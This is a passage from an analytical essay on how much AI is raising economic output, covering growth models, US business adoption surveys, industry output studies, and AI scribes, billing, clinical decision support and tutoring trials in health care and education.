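All of these limits assume that AI cannot do some important work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens if it can do all of it. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand (or become extremely valuable) for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size without limiting growth. Producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science are possible bottlenecks. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. Several of these are knowledge-based services, so on this account AI could automate a large part of office work without adding much to long-run growth.

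Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, using machines they control for physical tasks, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. Under those assumptions, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Output then grows in line with computing power, and no kind of work holds it back.

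In this model, wages end up no higher than the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. That argument fails if they also need land or energy that the AI economy uses, because they would have to compete for it.

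This is an account of where the economy might end up, with no date, and its assumption about physical work removes the obstacle that worries Jones. The assumption about computing power is also far from being met. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, the world's computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while Barnett's calculation needs tens of billions of AI workers. AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, but the gap gives some idea of how much would have to be built.

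### Why the limit hardly shows in ten-year forecasts

Cost disease is another form of the same problem, but the OECD economists Filippucci and colleagues found that it would reduce the gain from AI only slightly over a decade if workers and capital can move freely between sectors, or if customers switch readily enough to what has become cheaper.

Moving workers into sectors where productivity grows slowly can raise output. Suppose an economy has 50 office workers and 50 care workers, and AI doubles the number of reports each office worker produces. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by 33% if nobody can change jobs. People don't want twice as many reports with the same amount of care, so the price of reports falls sharply. If workers can move, about 9 of the 50 office workers switch to care work, and output rises by 37%. Part of the gain in office work is used to provide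 more care, even though each care worker produces no more than before. Filippucci and colleagues show that letting workers move raises output at any elasticity other than 1, where it makes no difference.

The OECD result does not contradict Jones, because the gains in the forecast are much smaller. If AI raises the productivity of all remote work by 30%, the OECD's figure for an exposed task, Barnett's formula gives a rise in total output of about 7.5% at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 10% at an elasticity of 10. People who disagree strongly about the elasticity should therefore still roughly agree on the gains over the next few years. With unlimited remote work, output would rise by 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and without limit at an elasticity of 10.

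In practice, workers cannot move this freely. An insurance clerk needs years of training to become a nurse, and may not want to. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed that nobody could change sector and that demand hardly responded to prices, gains concentrated in knowledge-based services added less to the total. History also suggests that the pace of change matters. English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work, and AI Frontiers notes that areas with more jobs of other kinds saw few riots or none.

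### What data would settle it

Prices would be the most direct evidence. In Barnett's formula, if the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the amount of remote work relative to other work cuts its relative price by 75% and halves relative spending on it. If the elasticity is 4, the relative price falls by only about 16% and relative spending rises by about 70%. Economists could therefore estimate the elasticity from how the price and quantity of legal drafting, translation or customer support change as AI expands the supply. They would need to count the work that AI does as well as the hours people put in, which official statistics are not set up to do.

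Early data could be misleading. Spending on computers rose as a share of income while firms were adopting them and fell only later, so a rising share of spending on AI in the next few years would fit either view. But an early estimate could also be too low, because firms take time to find ways around a shortage of people on site, for instance by redesigning a clinic so that one nurse can look after more patients.

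Experiments inside a sector would help with both problems. A hospital group could introduce an AI advice line in some towns before others and count how many in-person visits it replaces and how many it adds. Schools could introduce AI tutors in the same way and measure the change in hours of classroom teaching. The answers would probably vary widely, since a video call can replace a visit to discuss test results but not one to set a broken arm. Barnett's formula uses a single elasticity for the whole economy, and nobody has measured separate ones for medicine, teaching or construction.

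## Where AI has raised output so far

Without experiments like these, the evidence on where AI has raised output comes from business surveys, payroll records and the national accounts. It is fairly easy to find out who uses AI, but much harder to find out whether they produce more because of it.

### Which industries use AI

The main official source on business use of AI is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every 12 weeks, the bureau asks each business in a sample of 1.2 million whether it used AI in the past two weeks. In late October 2026, 25.0% said they had, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

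The sector figures below come from that compilation, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that also uses a separate survey of workers. The manufacturing figures are derived from the growth rates Allen reports.

| Sector | Businesses using AI | Date | Workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 |
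|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as software and publishing | 39.7% | spring 2026 | – |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | spring 2026 | 63% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% | late 2025 | 62% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | spring 2026 | – |
| All businesses | 19.8% | spring 2026 | 41% |
| Retail | about 14% | spring 2026 | – |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | late 2025 | about 40% |

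Education is among the heaviest users of AI, while farming, transport and construction lag behind, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which includes national results. But the survey covers only businesses, so it leaves out public schools, where most American teachers work. AI use in health care has stayed slightly above the national average. Nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, which suggests that AI is reaching consultations and paperwork before hands-on care.

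Payment records rank industries slightly differently. More than half of the businesses in an index from Ramp, a corporate spending company, were paying for AI by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Information and finance lead there too, but health care ranks below manufacturing and retail, possibly because the index misses AI features built into other software, such as a clinic's records system. Ramp's customers may also differ from other businesses.

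Changes in the Census Bureau's survey question make the trend in business AI use hard to follow. In September 2025, 10% of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that the figure jumped to 17.3% two months later, when the bureau began asking about "any" business function. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). In the next results, health care's figure fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, while the national figure hardly moved. The new wording may have caused the drop, but it could also be chance, since sector figures have a standard error of about 1–3 percentage points.

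### How much of the working week

The share of firms that use AI understates how many people use it, because most firms are tiny. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI. Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers were at a firm that used some form of AI. Only 12% of workers had used it every day of the previous week.

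Use is also narrow within firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help staff with tasks, and 2% had cut jobs because of it.

Hours of use matter more for output than the number of users. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI raised output during those hours by 30%, the figure the OECD uses for an exposed task, output over the whole week would rise by about 1%.

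Executives report similarly small effects. Nine in ten said AI had no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Orrell's *The Daily Scrape* (2026) summarises a later version of the survey, in which executives put AI's contribution at 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% in total, and expected three times as much per year over the next three years. However, executives are not typical workers and may not know how much their staff use AI.

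Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's 2026 Economic Index. Transport, food preparation and construction jobs each account for a smaller share of Claude use than of employment.

These figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own products. They probably overstate the share of programmers, because Anthropic sells a popular coding tool. They also classify conversations by task instead of by the user's job. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other tasks.

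Heavy use of AI does not imply a large gain. Conversations with AI about pharmacists' tasks contain about a twentieth as much text as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short answer that prevents a dangerous drug interaction could be worth more than hours of data cleaning.

### Output in the industries most exposed to AI

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on output directly, using administrative records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state by how exposed its jobs were to AI before the pandemic. An industry's score can differ between states because the mix of jobs differs. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. They then compared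 how output and jobs changed in more and less exposed industries within states once businesses could buy AI tools. Their method accounts for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a tax cut, or a whole industry across the country, such as a fall in the oil price.

Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket that by 2024, output was about 10% higher for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI. An industry one standard deviation above the average is typically more exposed than about five in six others. The paper's abstract gives 7%, which may be an average over the years since 2021. Total pay rose by 4.8% and employment by 3.9%, so output per worker was about 6% higher using the 10% figure and about 3% higher using the 7% figure.

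Workers received a small part of the gain. Pay is about 60% of output in these industries, so a 4.8% rise in pay is worth 2.9% of output, or 29% of a 10% gain. If output rose by only 7% and pay still rose by 4.8%, workers' part would be about 41%. Makridis and Johnston write that labour's share of output fell by five percentage points, but their own numbers imply that it fell from 60% to about 57%, or about 5% in relative terms.

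Employment rose by about 4% where AI was likely to need a person to work with it. Where AI was likely to do tasks alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly. The gains were concentrated in states where people change jobs often, which suggests that they depend on workers being able to do so.

AI probably did not cause the whole rise in output. The effect begins in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and Makridis and Johnston attribute it to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. But fewer than 5% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services even at the start of 2024, so these tools would have needed an enormous effect on the few firms that had them. The pandemic is another possible explanation. An industry could switch to remote work more easily in states where it had more programmers and writers, and the method would not remove that difference.

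The study also compares industries only with each other. If exposed industries take customers and workers from less exposed ones, the gap between them widens even if the country produces no more. The study does not follow workers between sectors, so it can't measure how much of this happened. It measures exposure to AI rather than use of it, and its data end in 2024, before large improvements in AI. Some of the 10% probably has other causes, because it is far above the 0.6% that executives report, although the two figures measure different things.

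### Jobs are weaker evidence

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) made a simpler comparison in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July. They ranked occupations by how often people used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for the tasks involved, and found that jobs and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations with high scores. They also used a 2017 ranking that rated routine, low-paid jobs as the easiest to automate, and found that employment did worse in the occupations it rated as at moderate or high risk.

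This is evidence against the idea that exposure to AI quickly destroys jobs, but it is weak evidence about whether AI raised output. An occupation can grow because AI makes its work cheaper and customers buy more, or because demand would have risen anyway. The period also includes the pandemic, which cut jobs in restaurants and shops much more than in offices.

A sector can also add jobs overall while hiring fewer beginners. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census working paper, found that employment of people aged 22–24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Rising interest rates may again be part of the cause, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* suggests for job postings in exposed occupations.

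### The companies that sell AI

The most visible gains so far have gone to the companies that make chips, run data centres and sell AI models. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. According to Orrell's summary, revenue per worker and profit margins rose at the seven and stayed flat at the rest. Their suppliers are benefiting too. Cisco, which makes network equipment, announced $5.3 billion of orders for AI infrastructure between January and mid-May 2026, according to Broady and colleagues.

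Spending on AI raises GDP before anyone has benefited from using it. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the United States, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP counts the $10 billion as investment and subtracts the imports, so it rises by $4 billion that year, even if nobody uses the data centre. A bank that rents computing power there becomes more productive only if its staff get more done with it. If the bank pays $10 million a year for AI and saves $10 million in staff time, the AI company's revenue goes up, but the bank produces no more for each dollar it spends.

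In the executive survey, a subsample of American firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, or about 1% of the roughly $190,000 that the United States produces per payroll job each year. The 0.6% gain that executives attribute to AI so far is worth about $1,100 per job a year, a little over half the expected spending. The comparison is rough, because the gain is an average across four countries and much of the spending is for benefits that firms expect later.

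The national accounts show faster productivity growth but not whether AI caused it. US labour productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year, so the growth came from other businesses, mostly services, as one would expect if office work were gaining most from AI. But Slok finds that productivity growth has not accelerated in the AI era after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

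Productivity figures for a single quarter are a poor guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later, the bureau raised it to 4.9%. In the same quarter, workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This drop fits Johnston and Makridis's finding that most of the gain goes to business owners, but the share had been falling for years before many firms used AI.

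## Whether time saved in health care becomes cheaper or better care

Health care businesses use AI slightly more than the average business. Researchers have measured the effects of AI scribes, which draft the notes of a visit, more closely than those of any other AI tool in health care. American Medical Association surveys found that the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a briefing by GAO, the US government's auditor. Scribes are a good test of whether health care can turn saved time into something patients notice, because doctors are widely thought to spend too long on notes.

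### Where a saved quarter of an hour can go

Suppose a scribe saves a doctor 15 minutes on each clinic day. The doctor might see another patient or go home earlier, depending partly on how insurers pay the clinic. Most American clinics work under fee-for-service, in which insurers pay separately for each visit or procedure. An extra visit brings in another fee, and a fuller note can justify a higher charge for the same visit.

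Some clinics instead receive a fixed amount per patient per year, an arrangement called capitation, so an extra visit brings in no money. The clinic gains only if it can look after more patients with the same staff, or if better care avoids treatment that the clinic would have to pay for.

Spending falls only if a clinic pays for fewer hours of work and passes the saving on, if insurers pay less per visit, or if patients need less care elsewhere. Fee-for-service payment encourages none of these. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), points out that when a visit takes less work but the fee stays the same, clinics can see more patients, and total spending rises.

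### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial published in NEJM AI, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to use the AI scribe Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those working as usual. For DAX Copilot the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

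The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If the whole effect came from those visits, Nabla cut the writing time in each of them by roughly 30%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar reduction of 28%, or 73 seconds per patient, from a comparison of emergency visits with and without a scribe, but the visits were not randomly assigned.

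A second trial followed 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin for 24 weeks. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually got the scribe, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The scribe reduced time on notes by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The saving is still 0.34 hours without a few outliers, according to Afshar and Baumann's slides on the trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fall in work outside scheduled hours is less certain, at 0.19 hours and no longer statistically significant once the outliers are removed. These clinicians had all agreed to use the tool and used it for most of their notes, which probably explains why they saved more time than the doctors in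 the other trial.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025, mostly by choice. For every 8 hours of scheduled patients, time on notes fell by 16 minutes (10%) and total time in the electronic record by 13 minutes (3%) among clinicians with a scribe, relative to the change among the other clinicians. Those with a scribe also saw about half a patient more per week. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

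| Study | Clinicians | Design | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 | randomised, two products | 9.5% with Nabla, no clear change with DAX |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | randomised, stepped-wedge | 0.34–0.36 hours a day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 | comparison of adopters and others over time | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours |

In the JAMA study's raw averages, time on notes fell by about 7 minutes among clinicians who got a scribe and rose by about 7 minutes among those who didn't, so half of the gap is an increase that the scribe is assumed to have prevented. Both groups also saw fewer patients than before, so the "extra" visits among clinicians with a scribe reflect a smaller decline.

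Only 32% of the adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, counting the 452 adopters without usage data as light users. Among those with data, the share was about 43%. Heavy users saved 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week. Other adopters might not save as much if they used the tool more, because doctors who find it useful will naturally use it more.

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) gives a far lower estimate of about two hours saved per physician per year, based on a rollout with more than 2.5 million uses. Saving 16 minutes a day would come to nearly 40 hours a year for a doctor with three full clinic days a week. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though the average over a whole rollout probably includes many doctors who hardly used the tool.

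The notes also get longer, according to another study that Wong (2026) describes in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*. The next doctor then has more to read, and none of these figures for time spent writing would include that extra reading time.

### Less exhausted doctors, and fewer human scribes

Doctors like scribes more than the minutes saved would suggest. In the NEJM AI trial, scores for burnout and workload improved with both products, including the one that did not clearly save time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56% without the scribe and 35% with it, although the improvement in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the JAMA study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*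 that time savings this small probably don't fully explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies found.

One plausible explanation is that a doctor who doesn't have to type can pay attention to the patient. Twenty patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more present, and found the notes easier to read.

Wisconsin also has the clearest example of money saved. Before the rollout, 250 of the health system's clinicians used virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely. That number has fallen to 35, and the health system spends $4.4 million a year less on the service. This is about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a human scribe, far more than anyone has measured from saving doctors' time. The AI saved this money by doing a job that people were already paid to do. Most clinics don't have this expense to cut, because most clinicians never had a human scribe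 (only 12 of the 66 in the trial had used one).

### Why bills can rise when notes improve

American clinics bill an office visit at one of several levels, up to level 5. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took, and the note is the evidence for both. A more complete note can therefore support a higher charge. Scribes also often suggest billing codes that the doctor might have left out (Advisory Board, 2026).

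Suppose a doctor sees 28 patients a week for 46 weeks a year, and better notes let the clinic bill one visit in 20 at a level that pays $40 more. The clinic then earns about $2,600 more a year for the same care.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who didn't, across nearly 1.2 million visits. The adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure Medicare uses to price medical work. That increase is worth about $3,044 per physician per year. They saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from more visits and half from billing more per visit. In a JAMA study of five health systems, Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller increase of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. The two studies are not independent, because UCSF was one of the five systems.

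PHTI cites a much larger figure, from a health system whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month after it introduced a scribe. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeats it. The figure comes from a report on customers of Suki, a company that sells scribes, and probably describes one of the more successful cases. Suki was advertising the increase as a benefit, which makes it odd evidence of a problem.

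Insurers say that hospitals are using AI to charge more for the same care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents a large group of American insurers, looked at diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth. In the tenth of hospitals where recorded case complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from about 4% in mid-2022 to over 12% in early 2025, according to Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. Blood transfusions, the expected treatment for serious cases, did not increase significantly. BCBSA's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that AI-assisted billing may account for about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide.

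The anaemia figures are striking, but choosing the hospitals with the fastest growth in complexity almost guarantees a rise in recorded diagnoses. Digital Health Insights calls the link to AI suggestive rather than definitive. The association has an interest in the answer, as do the hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated.

Another possibility is that doctors used to charge too little. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. Trilliant Health thinks fraud is an unlikely cause, and that doctors may have under-billed for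 years because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for overcharging.

This study can't separate the effects of scribes from other changes. It had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes spread quickly only towards the end of the period. Higher-level billing was also already becoming more common across the country. But other evidence supports the idea that scribes make records more accurate. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored 6,110 notes on how well they matched the billed diagnosis. Notes written with AI averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those written by people. UCSF found that insurers rejected no more of the adopters' claims.

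So both sides may be right. More accurate billing can also raise spending, because insurers set today's prices when notes left a lot out. If every clinic recorded 5% more complexity and prices stayed the same, spending on visits would rise by about 5% even though nobody had received more care. PHTI's workshop participants, who included insurers and health systems, generally favoured lowering prices to compensate. Some insurers have instead begun to pay less for all complex visits, which hurts clinics without a scribe, and these are more often small or rural.

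The insurers' $2.3 billion is about 0.04% of US health spending. The accounting firm PwC expects the medical costs of employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI-assisted documentation as one of the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Unless its effect has grown enormously, AI-assisted documentation can explain only a small part of that rise. Billing is the first thing these tools have visibly changed, which is a bigger worry for the view that health care will gain most from AI.

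### Software arguing with software

Prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before certain treatments, should be an easy case for AI because it consists almost entirely of forms. Each submission costs the insurer $40–50 and the doctor's side $20–30, and PHTI found that only 40% of these transactions are automated.

Providers now use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to judge them. If AI halves the cost of each exchange but doubles the number of exchanges per treatment, the cost per treatment stays the same. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars" of this kind, and PHTI found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the total cost of the system.

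The more promising idea is to settle the question during the visit. If software can show the doctor that the insurer will approve 12 physiotherapy sessions but needs more evidence for 18, most of the correspondence disappears. A pilot at Cleveland Clinic reported 68% fewer denials due to missing information and 88% fewer appeals. Those are the company's own figures, and the method will be hard to extend because insurers' rules differ so much. Of more than 5,000 procedures that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from all four.

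### AI that advises on diagnosis and treatment

Administrative work is the easiest target for AI, but a tool that prevents wrong diagnoses may be worth much more than one that speeds up record-keeping. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a test of such a tool in Nairobi, Kenya, by researchers from OpenAI, the clinic network Penda Health and the county government. The tool, AI Consult, ran in the background during visits and alerted the clinician when it found a likely mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. Independent physicians rated a random sample of about 5,700 visits for errors.

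Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All of those surveyed said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The result depended on fitting the tool into the clinics' routine and encouraging staff to use it, so just giving clinicians a chatbot might achieve much less.

The physicians rated written records, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean that more patients recover. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, it is evidence of better care in ordinary visits in a country much poorer than the United States. AI Consult gives clinicians something extra to read and respond to, so there is no reason to expect shorter visits.

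PHTI uses the treatment of high blood pressure to show how AI could also lower costs. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control, although effective drugs exist. Doctors typically adjust the dose at visits months apart, based on readings the patient brings. Software could check readings from a home monitor every day and recommend a change as soon as one is needed. PHTI cites randomised trials in which AI advice helped clinicians follow treatment guidelines more closely and helped lower patients' blood pressure.

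But as long as a clinician has to approve every recommendation, the clinician's time limits the number of patients. If a doctor had 1,000 such patients and spent two minutes a month checking one recommendation for each, that would take 33 hours a month, and under fee-for-service an ordinary visit usually pays better. One clinician at the workshop hoped to move beyond AI that advises, because it "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians".

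### AI that acts without a clinician, and the rules for it

If the software adjusted the dose by itself, the 33 hours would almost disappear. The largest savings could come from this kind of automation, but it also has the least evidence behind it. PHTI cites a pilot in which an autonomous AI coached patients with high blood pressure, and their readings fell meaningfully over 24 weeks. But the pilot had no comparison group, and readings that are unusually high when people join tend to fall anyway.

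Three kinds of rules hinder wider use, the first of which concerns who is responsible for mistakes. A doctor who signs a scribe's note is responsible for it, as Shryock (2026) stresses in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*. Doctors in the NEJM AI trial reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, and Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that such errors are hard to detect. Vendors can also update a scribe without telling the clinic, as Afshar and Baumann point out. Doctors therefore have to keep checking the notes, which uses up part of the time they save. When no doctor signs, it is much less clear who would pay for a mistake.

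Licensing is another obstacle, because American insurers pay licensed professionals and the organisations that employ them, and an AI system is neither. Regulators can also oversee the same tool more or less strictly depending on how and where a clinic uses it, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank.

Even after the Food and Drug Administration authorises an AI tool, Medicare's regional contractors decide separately whether to pay for it, so a company may have to make its case to six of them, TechTarget reports. Paying a fee for each use would create a different problem, because software can treat one more patient at almost no cost. A company that received $20 every time its program adjusted a dose would have a strong incentive to adjust doses often.

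PHTI's participants preferred prices that start high enough to attract developers and then fall as use grows, with payment tied to results. Medicare has begun to try something similar with its ACCESS model, a ten-year programme launched in July 2026. The model pays for outcomes in chronic disease, so companies using AI can earn money without billing for visits.

### How much of health care needs hands

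Even with perfect rules, software could do only part of the work. Nurses and care workers do much of the rest, which has to be done in person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 3.3 million registered nurses in the United States, 4 million home health and personal care aides, and 1.4 million nursing assistants. Excluding those in public hospitals and schools, these workers hold roughly a third of the 24 million jobs in health care and social assistance. Surgeons, dentists, physiotherapists, ambulance crews, hospital cleaners and cooks also have to be there in person.

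Nurses spend part of each shift on records, so their share of jobs overstates their share of hands-on hours. After both corrections, a reasonable guess is that a third to a half of the hours worked in health care are hands-on. Clinic doctors spend much more of their time on records. Those in the JAMA study spent about 7 hours in the electronic record, during and after visits, for every 8 hours of scheduled patients.

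This guess puts a rough limit on what software could save. If software can't help with half of a hospital's clinical hours, and AI raises output per hour in the other half by 30%, the figure the OECD uses for an exposed task, the hospital would need about 12% fewer clinical hours. Clinical staff account for 46% of hospital costs in Sahni and colleagues' figures, so the saving would be about 5% of costs, at the low end of their estimate of 5–10% for US health spending as a whole. To realize that saving, the hospital would have to employ fewer people. By comparison, scribes have so far saved less than 3% of a clinic day.

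The calculation leaves out care that AI makes unnecessary. An algorithm that keeps someone's blood pressure down may prevent a stroke, and with it weeks of nursing that no software could have done. AI in diagnosis and treatment could therefore matter more for costs than AI in administration, even though it saves clinicians less time. Without such prevention, reducing hands-on care would take robots.

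### What would show a real saving

The total cost per patient per year, including hospital stays, drugs and the AI itself, could show whether care has become cheaper if measured alongside the patient's health. Minutes per note and revenue per doctor can't show this. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate scribes' effect on the number of visits from their effects on billing and total spending. Of these effects, only extra visits would be a gain for patients.

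Organisations that receive a fixed payment per patient have been slow to adopt such tools, though they should be the best place to look for cheaper care, since they keep what they save. In a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward lower total costs, only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition, and they used it in addition to ordinary care. PHTI suggests several reasons. A clinic usually also has patients whose insurers pay per visit, so it can't easily reorganise around one group. It also has to pay for the software and retraining up front, while the savings come later and partly go to someone else.

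Fixed payment creates a different problem when the amount rises with the number of diagnoses recorded for a patient. Medicare pays private insurers this way, and Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations that it had exaggerated patients' diagnoses. A scribe that records more diagnoses makes patients look sicker, so their costs would seem low for people in such poor health even if the clinic had spent as much on them as before.

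The cleanest test would randomly assign clinics on fixed payments to use AI or not, then compare the actual cost of all their patients, without adjusting for diagnoses recorded after the trial began. It would need to be large, because a few very ill patients account for much of the spending. If the standard deviation of yearly costs is twice the average, detecting a 10% saving takes about 6,400 patients per group by the usual formula. Detecting a 2% saving, which is closer to what scribes might plausibly achieve, takes about 160,000. The trial would need even more because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike.

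## Whether AI tutors raise learning, and what that is worth

Clinics can use the time AI saves to fit in more visits and earn more fees. Schools don't earn such fees, but AI could let them teach as much for less money, for example by replacing a paid tutor with software that works as well. It could also help pupils learn more in the same lessons at no extra cost.

The benefit that a trial of AI tutors can demonstrate depends on its comparison group. If pupils learn as much with an AI tutor as with a human tutor, a school could teach the same amount for less money. If they learn more than pupils in ordinary lessons, it could teach more for the same money. Most trials so far compare AI with ordinary lessons.

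Researchers state learning gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average gain across 14 experiments with AI at 0.19, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. It cites an average of 0.29 for structured human tutoring, and a median of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of all kinds of educational programmes. The average for AI looks respectable, but the results of the largest trials of 2026 differ widely.

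### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned some classes to use the Gemini model in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a class discussion and summed up. Gemini ran in a mode that mostly asks questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a solution outright.

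An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. They spent no more time on maths, so they learned more in the same hours. The classes cost a little more, because they needed a device for every two pupils and the researchers stationed a helper at each school.

A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. All of the benefit was in grade 8. In grade 7, pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the others, though there were only 16 such classes and a few teachers could account for the result.

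Google describes the overall gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is large for eight weeks partly because typical progress there is slow, at an implied 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations or so a year.

### A tutor few pupils talked to in Tennessee

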